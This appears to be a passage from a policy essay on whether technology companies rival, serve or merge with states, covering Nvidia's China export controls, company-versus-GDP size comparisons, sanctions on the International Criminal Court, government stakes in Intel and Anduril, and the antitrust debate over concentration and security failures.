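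The government later relaxed its position on its own terms. It licensed some H20 sales in August 2025, and officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue, but it never published a rule requiring this. In February 2026 it licensed small quantities of the stronger H200, which must pass through the United States for inspection and are subject to a 25 percent tariff there. Nvidia earned about $60 million under the H20 licences and, by the time it filed the report, nothing under the H200 ones. The Chinese government meanwhile discouraged customers from buying Nvidia's chips. Nvidia concluded that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market.

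Nvidia wanted to sell the chips and the government stopped it, so this is a case of a democratic government overriding a company that disagreed with it. Nvidia may well have helped persuade officials to issue the later licences, but the decision was still theirs. However, a government can override a company much more easily when the company bears the cost, which is an important limit on what this case shows. The controls cost Nvidia's shareholders a great deal but did almost no harm to the American armed forces, since a ban on exports leaves more chips for buyers at home.

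Brazil forced Elon Musk's platform X to comply with its court orders, even though X is an American company. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge had the country's internet providers block X, which had refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in Brazil. Musk publicly attacked the judge, but by October X had complied, paid its fines and come back online. *The Technopolar World* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Columbia University students, lists this as a company's unsuccessful attempt to act independently in geopolitics. Brazil prevailed because X wanted to keep its millions of Brazilian users.

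The study distinguishes three roles that a technology company can play in world affairs. It can be an object that states fight over, as with TikTok; an arena where others act, as Facebook was when Russia tried to influence the 2016 US election; or an actor that makes its own choices. Many events that seem to show corporate power involve companies only as objects or arenas. Aiken and colleagues conclude that companies can behave as geopolitical actors "until governments decide otherwise", and predict that states will keep the advantage.

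### Is Nvidia bigger than Japan?

People often cite figures for companies' size to argue that they rival states. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*, which rejects the prediction that corporations will displace states, notes that companies are often called "colossal" compared with smaller countries. Bosoer compares market values with GDP in this way. Nvidia, the most striking example, was worth about $4.6 trillion in late January 2026. Its annual report gives a share price of $187.67, and dividing its net profit of $120.1 billion for the year by its earnings of $4.90 per share gives about 24.5 billion shares. Japan's GDP is a little over $4 trillion a year, so Nvidia seems bigger than Japan.

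A company's market value is what investors would pay today for all the profits they expect it to earn from now on, while GDP is the value that a country's workers and businesses add in a single year. Comparing the two is like comparing the price of one family's house with another family's annual salary. In January, investors were paying about 38 times Nvidia's profit for the year, so most of the $4.6 trillion was for money the company had not yet earned.

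One can also turn the comparison round and put a price on a country. The value today of a yearly flow Y that grows at rate g, when investors discount the future at rate r, is

V = Y / (r − g).

Slovakia's GDP is around $150 billion a year. Assuming 2 percent growth and a 5 percent discount rate, its future output would be worth $150 billion divided by 0.03, or $5 trillion, which is more than Nvidia's market value. Nobody can buy Slovakia's output, and the estimate is very sensitive to both rates, but the calculation shows how much the result can depend on whether a country's economy is measured as a stock or a flow.

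Replacing market value with sales does not solve the problem. Nvidia's sales include what it pays TSMC for making its chips and other firms for memory, and those sums are the suppliers' output. UNCTAD's *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002), from the United Nations trade and development body, calls it "conceptually flawed" to set sales against GDP, and proposes estimating what a company itself adds:

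value added = pay and benefits + depreciation + profit before tax.

For Nvidia, operating profit is a better last term than profit before tax, because it leaves out gains on investments in other companies. It came to $130.4 billion in the year to January 2026. Nvidia publishes no total for pay, but its accounts set limits on the answer. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Proxy filing summary* (2026) gives a gross margin of 71.1 percent, which on revenue of $215.9 billion leaves about $153.5 billion after the direct cost of the products. The $23 billion between that figure and operating profit went on research, sales and administration, and includes most of the company's pay and depreciation. Some of it also went to outside suppliers. Value added was therefore at least $130 billion and probably not much above $154 billion. (The direct costs include a little pay and depreciation too, but Nvidia has other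 companies make its chips.)

| Measure | Nvidia, year to January 2026 | A country of similar size on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Market value against GDP (stock against flow) | $4.6 trillion | Japan, a little over $4 trillion |
| Value added against GDP (flow against flow) | $130 billion to $154 billion | Slovakia, around $150 billion |
| Company revenue against government revenue | $216 billion | Denmark, $219 billion |

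On a like-for-like basis, Nvidia is about the size of Slovakia's economy, and the common comparison exaggerates its size about thirtyfold. UNCTAD's list for 2000 also put a company, the tobacco maker Philip Morris, on a par with Slovakia. The largest company on that list was Exxon, whose value added of $63 billion placed it 45th in a combined ranking of countries and companies, near Chile and Pakistan. De Grauwe and Camerman, in *Are Multinationals Really Bigger Than Nations?*, also used value added and found multinationals surprisingly small compared with many countries. They saw no sign that multinationals had grown relative to nations over the previous 20 years. UNCTAD found that the hundred largest companies' share of world GDP rose from 3.5 percent in 1990 to 4.3 percent in 2000, though the share of the top fifty had fallen slightly.

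Nvidia's figures are already out of date. In the second quarter of its next financial year, the company reported revenue of $96.2 billion and a gross margin of 75 percent. A year at that rate would leave about $290 billion after direct costs, close to Finland's GDP but only about 7 percent of Japan's.

The comparison with government revenue in the table's last row uses figures from *Top 100 Economies* (Martins, 2026), a Católica Lisbon study that ranks governments and companies by annual revenue. Companies hold 67 of the top hundred places, but countries hold the first twelve, and the US government's $8.6 trillion is about forty times Nvidia's latest revenue. Unlike Nvidia, which has to find buyers, Denmark can raise its revenue by passing a law. However, most of Denmark's revenue is already committed to pensions, hospitals and schools, while Nvidia's managers had $130 billion of operating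 profit, more than Britain spends on its armed forces, to manage for tax, invest or distribute to shareholders.

Even a correct measure of size is little guide to whether a company or a state can sideline the other. In Martins's ranking, Walmart takes in well over twice as much as Microsoft, and the drug distributor McKesson also ranks far above it, yet neither could shut down a defence ministry's email. Many of the large Chinese companies on the list, such as the electricity grid operator State Grid, belong to the Chinese state, so their size is not evidence that companies rival states. Martins himself calls it imprecise to conclude that companies are more powerful than countries. In Dahl's terms, money is part of the base of power but does not determine its scope. Correcting the measure of size therefore removes a bad argument for the rival-power view without showing that states prevail.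 Nvidia has a hold over governments because they have difficulty buying comparable chips elsewhere, and it would still have that hold if it were a tenth of its size.

### When governments hold back

Supporters of the rival-power view can accept almost all of this and still reply that fear of the consequences protects the companies. A government may not use its legal powers because it fears it would lose a service its army relies on, slow the economy or anger millions of users.

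The TikTok case shows why this view is plausible but hard to prove. In 2024 Congress, citing national security, passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold its American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The government plainly had the authority to enforce the ban, but President Trump repeatedly extended the deadline. Aiken and colleagues report that the public disliked the idea of a ban, which fits the view that enforcement was too unpopular. They also report that the administration offered China lower tariffs in return for a deal, so the delay may have preserved leverage in those negotiations. Or Trump may simply have wanted the app to survive. Any of these reasons could explain the extensions, so the extensions alone don't show which is right.

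The claim that governments hold back because they depend on technology companies becomes testable when it predicts where they will hold back. If it counts every unused power as proof of corporate strength and every used one as an exception, no evidence could refute it, and it explains nothing. Suppose a ministry's only cloud supplier and a popular video app both refuse a lawful order to hand over records. If the government fines only the app, dependence on the cloud supplier is a likely reason, though officials might just dislike the app. If the ministry then signs a second cloud supplier and the government fines the first a month later, the case for dependence is much stronger, because only that dependence has changed. Internal papers in which officials weigh the loss of the service would also support the claim.

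The record so far is mixed. China's leaders went after shopping, payment and ride-hailing companies while sparing the hardware makers they needed more, and eased off when growth weakened. Both choices suggest that even a government with few legal limits considers the damage its actions might do. But that government acted first and discovered much of the damage afterwards, so the prospect of damage did not protect Ant. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic also counts against the reply, since the department gave up a model it admitted relying on.

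Bremmer also argued in 2025 that no government can move fast enough to rein in the AI companies, and that any rules for today's models would be out of date before they took effect. This is persuasive about detailed supervision, where officials must understand a product well enough to say how it should behave, but much less so about simple prohibitions. The Shanghai exchange stopped the Ant listing a day after regulators summoned Ma, and Washington closed the Chinese market to the H20 by telling Nvidia it now needed a licence.

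## The view that companies serve as instruments of states, or have merged with them

Some writers think technology companies matter to national security mainly because governments can use them as weapons. In their view, the state harms a foreign government or institution by forbidding a company to serve it, and the company carries out the order. Others think technology companies and the American state are now so closely intertwined that neither simply commands the other. Both groups reject the idea that companies and governments are opponents, but they disagree about whether executives help make the decisions.

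### How a network becomes a weapon

The first view owes most to Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, who begin with how networks grow. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. In the simplest model, the chance that a newcomer picks node i is

P(i) = kᵢ / Σkⱼ,

where kᵢ is the number of ties node i already has and the sum covers every node in the network. A bank with eight ties then gains new ones eight times as fast as a bank with one, so the gap between them tends to widen. The effect is stronger for services that become more useful as more people join. Someone who dislikes Facebook gains little from a better network if their friends stay behind.

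Over time a few nodes become hubs that everyone else has trouble avoiding. The companies that build them want efficiency and market share and aren't thinking about foreign policy. But most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States, and a government with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information on whatever passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one person could watch everybody. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

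Governments have used SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, both to obtain financial records and to cut off Iranian banks. A group of banks set it up near Brussels in 1973, and by 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions. In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked for its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. In 2018 the United States wanted Iranian banks cut off again, but the EU did not. SWIFT, although based in Belgium, disconnected them under threat of American sanctions and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

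To use a hub, a government needs authority over it and also laws and agencies that let it act. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States had all of these for finance but only half of what it needed for the internet. American agencies could make the big internet companies hand over data, and by one estimate 70 percent of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. But the US government had few legal means of making companies cut off a foreign state. It had long promised to keep online business free of government control, and it had written exceptions for technology companies into its sanctions on Iran.

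The theory has limits. It does not apply to goods that many sellers offer and that need no shared network. Hubs also give the states they are used against a reason to build alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, so German engineers turned to wireless. The theory also explains little about what companies want. SWIFT resisted government pressure for much of the 1990s, so a hub's managers can matter as long as governments do not press very hard.

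In 2025 the same two political scientists, Farrell and Newman, argued that the United States no longer holds the chokepoints alone. *The Weaponized World Economy* dates the change to that June, when Washington announced a framework deal with China and was learning what it is like to have chokepoints used against it. Farrell, in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, quotes the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Washington softened some of its threats to keep supplies coming. Farrell and Newman also accuse the Trump administration of gutting the offices that analyse such dependencies. If they are right, the United States could keep its hubs and still lose much of its ability to use them well.

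### The prosecutor's email

American companies may not serve people under American sanctions. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The report, published by PBS as *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, also quoted staff who said that contractors and charities had cut back their work for the court because they feared becoming targets themselves.

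Brad Smith of Microsoft told journalists that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That does not contradict the AP report, since Microsoft could have closed Khan's account while still serving the rest of the court, and the sanctions then named Khan, not the court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays a denial that does contradict the AP report, in which Microsoft said that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

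The dispute matters less for the instrument view than it might seem, because the pressure came from Washington in both versions. If Microsoft closed the account, it almost certainly did so because of the sanctions, since it had no other obvious reason to cut off a paying customer's chief prosecutor. If the court moved first, it probably did so because of what it expected Microsoft to do.

*Life under sanctions* (2026) noted that the International Criminal Court still depended on American companies for its daily work. In September 2026 the court decided to give up every system belonging to a company under American jurisdiction, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews in *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). Ten days later, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported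 that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, had dropped the court for fear of American sanctions. A customer that replaces Microsoft with a European firm is still exposed to pressure from Washington if that firm has American customers, banks or suppliers to lose.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole and gave it and its supporters a six-month ultimatum (Anderson, *US sanctions against the ICC*, 2026). The court called the move an "assault on the rule of law" (AFP, *US sanctions*, 2026).

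Reports conflict about what happened to the International Criminal Court's software. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant found that the US Treasury had issued an open-ended licence on the same day, allowing American IT companies to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. But a Finnish report in November, Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), said the sanctions were blocking Microsoft's services. A defence lawyer at the court had already told the Russian news agency TASS in September that Microsoft had stopped working with the court, according to Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026), though that is one person's word. Both accounts could be true, because a licence allows a company to serve the court but doesn't require it to.

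If de Volkskrant described the licence accurately, the US government has chosen which services the court may keep and can change that choice at any time. At least against an institution it has put under sanctions, it now seems to have the chokepoint power over digital services that Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 it lacked.

### The Hague and Washington

Evidence that the United States can override its technology companies should reassure an official in Washington who depends on Microsoft and worries that the company might refuse an order from the American government. The same evidence should alarm an official in The Hague who worries that Microsoft would obey such an order.

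The remedies also differ. The American official can write stricter contracts or ask Congress for a law. The Dutch official has to look for suppliers outside American jurisdiction and then, as the ProcoliX case shows, ask whether those suppliers would withstand pressure. *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* (Quell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Dutch government was already preparing for sanctions on the court. Crooked Timber's *“Reciprocal” Digital Sovereignity* argues that America's allies can no longer ignore the risk that American technology companies will act against democracy as part of a business strategy aligned with the state. It compares this concern with the suspicion many Western observers already have of Huawei's equipment and ByteDance's software.

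Using a company as a weapon also harms the state that does it. Researchers in Finland told Demokraatti that the sanctions on the court could be the point at which Europe really starts to reduce its technological dependence. The scholar Benjamin Thorne, interviewed in Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026), suggested that the American administration may see the court as "an institutional pilot". A ministry that expects to be next has good reason to start reducing its own dependence now, though this is slow and much harder for a national administration than for a court.

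Microsoft bears part of this cost because it loses the foreign customers, so it has an interest in exemptions like the October licence, whether or not it asked for this one. The State Department gave de Volkskrant a different reason, saying that sanctions often include exemptions that suit American economic and security interests. With companies this large, those interests are hard to tell apart from the companies' own.

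### Assets that argue back

Bradford calls technology companies "central assets for governments". According to the French text of the same article, *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* (2026), governments once paid for military technology that later came into civilian use, whereas armed forces now adapt commercial products developed in Silicon Valley. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI and Chinese companies about 10 percent, which makes the American companies very useful to Washington.

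Bradford thinks that governments can still coerce these companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once hinted that the company might withhold its products from the European Union because of EU rules, but withdrew the threat within days. Bradford concludes that OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market. ECAEF's essay *The battle for AI sovereignty* goes further, arguing that states now capture companies whose technology has become critical, the reverse of the usual worry that companies capture the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Its leading example is the Pentagon's move against Anthropic in February 2026.

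But Bradford also observes that American technology companies present themselves as indispensable in the race against China, and that this argument has helped them fend off binding rules because lawmakers find it persuasive. Being useful to the state gives a company a way to influence it. A company that supplies an army has its own opinions about what the state should do, and officials listen to them. At some point it becomes misleading to call such a company an instrument.

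Bremmer thought in 2025 that the United States had passed that point. He argues that technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state were trying to take it over, because AI, quantum computing and biotechnology cannot grow to full scale without state support and because competition between great powers has made public office more valuable. Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Bremmer says Musk used it to purge civil servants and collect government data while still running his own companies. He fears a "hybrid Leviathan" in which public institutions serve a narrow technology elite. He thinks companies in China, by contrast, serve the Communist Party, but he expects citizens to have little say under either system.

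In a related argument, the law professor Julie Cohen treats the leaders of large technology companies as oligarchs, who hold power personally and support institutions only when doing so secures their authority (reviewed in Cofone, 2026, *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It*). On this account, decisions that public law used to govern move into privately owned systems.

Bremmer's examples suggest that the fusion was less complete than he feared. He names Tesla among the companies that lost out as governments turned away from free trade, although Musk runs Tesla and was then at the height of his influence in Washington. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and within days was quarrelling with Trump in public. An arrangement that depends on a friendship between two men can end quickly, but it can also resume. Herbst (2026) reported in *The Charter* that by October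 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had named Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, to help lead a Pentagon technology effort called Project Meridian. Both men's companies are Pentagon contractors.

### When the government owns shares

Buying shares seems the most literal way for a state to merge with a company, but how much control it gains depends on the terms. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of the American chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid out. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got an option to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business.

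As a shareholder, then, the government has less say than an ordinary investor with the same stake, who could vote against the management. The option gives it some influence over one decision, because a sale of the factories could let it buy shares cheaply at the other owners' expense. That fits the security aim of keeping Intel making advanced chips. For anything else it wants from the company, the government has to rely on law, purchases and pressure, which it already had before the deal. Trump had applied such pressure two weeks earlier, when he publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

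The government's stake in Intel may matter more for its effect on the government's own motives. The Treasury now gains when Intel's shares rise, while other officials decide which chips the government buys and which exports to restrict. If an official favours Intel, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the official is protecting national security or the value of the government's investment.

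The second stake is in an Anduril business. Anduril is a defence start-up, not one of the dominant technology firms. On 6 October 2026 Trump announced a shipyard for building submarines at Sparrows Point, Maryland. Anduril is due to invest $3.7 billion, alongside a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion, and Trump said taxpayers would receive 40 percent of the yard. Anduril told the news site Defense One that the stake is in a new subsidiary that will run the yard. Herbst found no published terms, so it is unknown how much control the government will have. A 40 percent stake might be enough to block major decisions if the shares carry votes; otherwise the government would only receive part of the profits. Even a strong position in the subsidiary would not by itself give the government a vote in the parent company.

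Herbst thinks the announcement can be read as the government taking control of a private arms maker or as the two merging. He compares the second reading to the British East India Company, which grew under a royal charter until its army was about twice the size of Britain's. The Crown took India from the company only after the uprising of 1857. The comparison is a warning about how late a state may act, but the East India Company commanded soldiers and governed territory, and Anduril does neither.

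### Where the two views part

The instrument view and the merger view lead to different predictions only when executives want something that officials do not. If companies are instruments, officials set the policy and companies adapt to it, even at a loss. If companies and the state have merged, executives help set the policy, so it should shift towards their interests before it is announced.

Suppose a defence ministry plans to split a satellite contract among three firms. The firm that now holds the whole contract objects, and its chief executive sits on the ministry's advisory board. If the ministry splits the contract anyway, the firm is behaving like an instrument. If the ministry drops the plan after a board meeting, the executive has steered policy, but the public will only see the ministry renew the contract. As with other nondecisions, people could learn what had happened only from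 a withdrawn draft or an official's account.

Most of the open disputes support the instrument view. SWIFT gave up its Iranian members under threat, and American export rules cost Nvidia sales in China. In September 2026 Trump boasted that he had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". A month later the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI as well as Anthropic, although OpenAI was by then a Pentagon supplier in good standing. AI-backed political networks raised more than $300 million in 2026, according to a count that Herbst cites. Companies that were already part of the government would have less need to spend so much to influence it.

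These cases may give a distorted picture, however, because a merged system would produce few open disputes. A clearer sign of a merger would be the government treating insiders better than outsiders. Herbst reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon chose eight AI suppliers for its classified systems, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. That choice is consistent with favouritism towards insiders, but also with a government that simply rewards obedient suppliers. A better test would be how the government responds when an insider refuses an order. If SpaceX insisted on terms like those for which the government punished Anthropic, and the government gave way, the merger view would gain a good deal of support.

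Even then, officials might give way because they had no other rocket. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 big national security launches in 2025 and also sells the government Starshield, a satellite service for official customers. Musk was in favour in early 2025, out of favour that June and back in an official role by October 2026, while the government needed SpaceX's rockets throughout, so comparing these periods could help separate the effect of access from that of dependence. The launches are weak evidence because the government assigns them well in advance. The contracts it decided on in each period would be better evidence. If SpaceX did much better in them when Musk was in favour, and its rivals' rockets were no worse at those times, then access is a more likely explanation than dependence.

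## The dispute over whether concentration weakens or strengthens security

A government that fully controls its technology suppliers can still suffer from having so few of them. An obedient supplier may innovate slowly, depend on a rival power, or have an outage that stops several ministries at once. Americans have argued about these dangers mainly in the debate over breaking up large technology companies, in which both sides appeal to national security. The breakups would rely on antitrust law, which forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means.

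The security case for breaking the companies up has support on the left and the right. *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (Sitaraman 2020) proposes undoing mergers and separating online platforms from the businesses that trade on them. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick 2022), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes a similar argument but supports two milder bills that were then before the Senate. Both argue that concentration slows innovation and ties American firms to China, and that the companies invoke national security to avoid regulation. By contrast, *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that only very large companies can pay for the research the country needs.

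Several of these authors have a stake in the outcome. Sitaraman, a law professor, was a longtime adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was then running for president on a promise to break the companies up. Ellis was general counsel of Rumble, a video platform that was suing Google. Google has publicly listed ITIF among the policy groups it supports. Ellis and Frederick cite a Politico finding that all 12 former security officials who signed a 2021 letter against antitrust bills had ties to large technology companies. The letter's arguments may still be right, but its signatures are poor evidence on their own.

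### Innovation and research money

The critics' view of innovation goes back to a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than a newcomer does. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a product that nobody else sells, and could develop a better one that would earn $120 million. The new product would replace the old one, so the company would gain only $20 million a year. A newcomer with no existing product could gain up to $120 million. Sitaraman cites AT&T as an example, as do Ellis and Frederick. In the 1930s, when AT&T held the American telephone monopoly, its research arm, Bell Labs, built an answering machine, but managers suppressed it for fear that people would make fewer calls.

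The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with market power were better placed to innovate because they could afford to take risks. Bell Labs also supports this view, since AT&T's monopoly profits helped pay for the invention of the transistor. Laskai and Foster, writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, reviewed research on firm size that mostly favours critics of concentration. Larger firms get fewer patents per dollar of research, and their inventions tend to be incremental. ITIF replies that patent counts are the wrong measure, because frontier AI and quantum computing need concentrated spending that many small firms could not match even together.

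OpenAI's history fits both accounts. The company was small when it built ChatGPT, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked why Microsoft had a research division if 250 people could build it. But OpenAI had accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, largely because computing had become expensive.

AT&T's 1956 settlement with the government provides better evidence. The company kept its telephone monopoly but had to license its existing patents free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut them out. This supports the critics' claim that monopolies hold back innovation. However, the settlement increased innovation by opening access to AT&T's technology, without breaking up the company.

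ITIF puts the research spending of the five largest American technology companies at more than $150 billion a year. Curley and Feddo (2022), in *FDI and National Security*, give a total of $155 billion for 2021, against less than $8 billion for the five largest defence contractors. The comparison is somewhat misleading because more than a third of the $155 billion is Amazon's spending on "technology and content", which includes the cost of running data centres as well as research. Much of the rest goes into phones, search and advertising. Ellis and Frederick think smaller firms such as Anduril and the drone software maker Shield AI do more for defence.

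Whether a break-up would reduce useful research depends on what the government separates. Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram, as Sitaraman notes, and could still pay for expensive projects. Sitaraman also proposes more public research funding, which Congress would have to sustain. Dividing up a cloud company's data centres would be riskier. *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (Bateman, 2019) notes that only Amazon and Microsoft had qualified to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's planned worldwide "war cloud", which needed a vast network of protected data centres.

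The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and gave the replacement contract to four companies, adding Google and Oracle. The shortage of bidders was therefore partly due to how officials had designed the original contract. All four companies are very large, though, so Bateman's point about scale still holds.

### Exposure to China

Sitaraman argues that Beijing has more leverage when there are only a few companies, all wanting access to the Chinese market, than when there are many, some of which would choose to stay out. Apple is the strongest example. In 2022, according to Ellis and Frederick, it assembled nearly all its iPhones, iPads and Macs in China and earned almost a fifth of its revenue there. In 2017, it agreed to move Chinese users' iCloud data and the encryption keys to servers inside the country.

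In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised them but often lacked the expertise to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft said within days that it had ended the practice.

Defenders of the companies say that breaking them up would help China. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument for Facebook in his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing. Bateman adds that the biggest platforms are especially useful to American intelligence agencies because people everywhere use them and the agencies can demand the platforms' data. If users moved to Alibaba or Baidu, the agencies would lose that access. But TikTok won its huge American audience while Facebook owned Instagram and WhatsApp, so size has not kept Chinese rivals out.

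The critics show that large companies are exposed to China, but they don't show that smaller ones would be less exposed. Sitaraman concedes that small firms with thin profits might in theory depend on China more, but dismisses the possibility because large firms are eager to operate there, which is not evidence about small firms. When China imposed sanctions in October 2024 on Skydio, a fairly small American drone maker that supplies the US Army, the company lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone. Apple relies on China because its factories and their suppliers are there, and three smaller companies in its place would probably use the same ones.

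Rules that directly limit companies' exposure to China seem more promising than a break-up. Export licence requirements stopped Nvidia's chip sales to China without changing the company's size. Ellis and Frederick themselves recommend a ban on joint ventures with Chinese state-owned companies, which would apply to both large and small firms.

### When a shared system fails

Sitaraman quotes Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, who warned that relying on a single national champion concentrates vulnerability "in a single point". Three later incidents illustrate how much damage one failure can do.

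In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, explained in 2024 how they did it. When someone signs in, Microsoft's servers issue a digital pass and sign it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key from 2016 that should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too, so they could use that one key to forge passes to mailboxes in many organisations.

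The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier and still did not know how the hackers had got it. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs available only with a more expensive licence. These findings support the critics, because a company whose customers cannot easily leave has less reason to spend money protecting them. But the board also found that other big cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, so size alone does not explain the failure.

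The second incident began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Its software runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a firm that models cloud risks for insurers, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. The crashes affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers, but caused so much damage because airlines, hospitals and banks ran essential services on those machines.

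On 20 October 2025 Amazon's cloud failed in northern Virginia, where the company has its largest cluster of data centres. Two automated processes were updating the internet address of a database service at the same time and left it blank, so other programs could no longer find the database. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but systems that relied on the database had fallen so far behind that full recovery took about 15 hours. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received more than 17 million reports from users worldwide. The British tax authority was among the organisations affected.

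Concentration can also help defenders. Microsoft can send a repair to Windows computers worldwide, and Laskai and Foster credit the company with slowing the SolarWinds attack by making computers quarantine the malicious program. A large cloud company can afford better security staff than most government departments. These benefits are harder to count than outages, because nobody records the breaches that would have happened if each department had run its own servers.

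### Why splitting a company may not help

The usual break-up proposals would not have prevented any of these failures. If Amazon's cloud business had split from its online shop, it would still have had the same data centres in Virginia. An independent Microsoft email company would still have held the key that was stolen. CrowdStrike was never one of the dominant technology companies and had less than a fifth of its market.

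Dividing a single service among several companies would go further, but they might all continue to run the same software. Suppose there are n providers, and each has a probability p of failing on its own during a crisis. All of them also use a shared component that fails with probability q and takes every provider down with it. The chance that they all fail is then

P(all fail) = q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

If each provider independently fails 2 percent of the time, and a component they all share fails 1 percent of the time, a single provider is down about 3 percent of the time. With four providers, the chance of total failure drops to about 1 percent. Adding more cannot bring it below 1 percent, because the shared component would still fail that often. Without the shared component, the chance of all four failing together would be about one in six million.

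Even that benefit depends on customers being able to switch. Suppose four agencies each use a different provider, none can move quickly, and the government needs all four agencies working. The chance that at least one provider fails is

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)⁴,

or nearly 9 percent, about three times the risk with a single provider. The government would have exchanged a rare total failure for more frequent partial ones. That is a good exchange if the other agencies can cover for the one that is down, and a bad one if its work is indispensable.

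An attack in early 2021 showed that having many separate operators can do little for security when they all run the same software. Hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software on servers that organisations ran themselves. KrebsOnSecurity reported at least 30,000 victims in the United States. Microsoft's centrally run email service was not affected.

A government reduces this kind of risk by using different software for its backup systems and practising the switch to them. It can do both through its own purchasing rules, without an antitrust case, as long as there is a second product to buy. Competition policy matters because it can keep that second product on the market. A break-up might also help if the new companies rewrote their software independently, but that would take years.

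### Foreign buyers

Curley and Feddo warn that breaking up the large technology companies could leave American technology "up for grabs". They worry about small businesses inside these companies, such as makers of health trackers and self-driving cars, which have relied on the parent company's money and staff. Some would struggle to find new investors on their own, and Chinese investors might step in. CFIUS, the government committee that screens foreign investment, is supposed to prevent this. Feddo used to oversee it at the Treasury, and he and Curley ask Congress to keep it well funded.

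The committee reviewed 313 deals in 2020, up from 65 in 2009, but the United States had more than 17,000 venture capital deals in 2021. Curley and Feddo reasonably conclude that the committee misses some dangerous deals, though their examples suggest that it acts firmly on those it notices. It made a Chinese company give up its majority stake in PatientsLikeMe, a health data business, and ended a joint venture between Chinese investors and Ekso Bionics, which makes robotic exoskeletons.

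The government would almost certainly notice a court-ordered sale of a well-known product, and it could insist on approving the buyer. A company can also be split without a sale by giving its shareholders shares in each part, as AT&T did in 1984. The greater danger comes years later, when one of the parts gets into difficulty.

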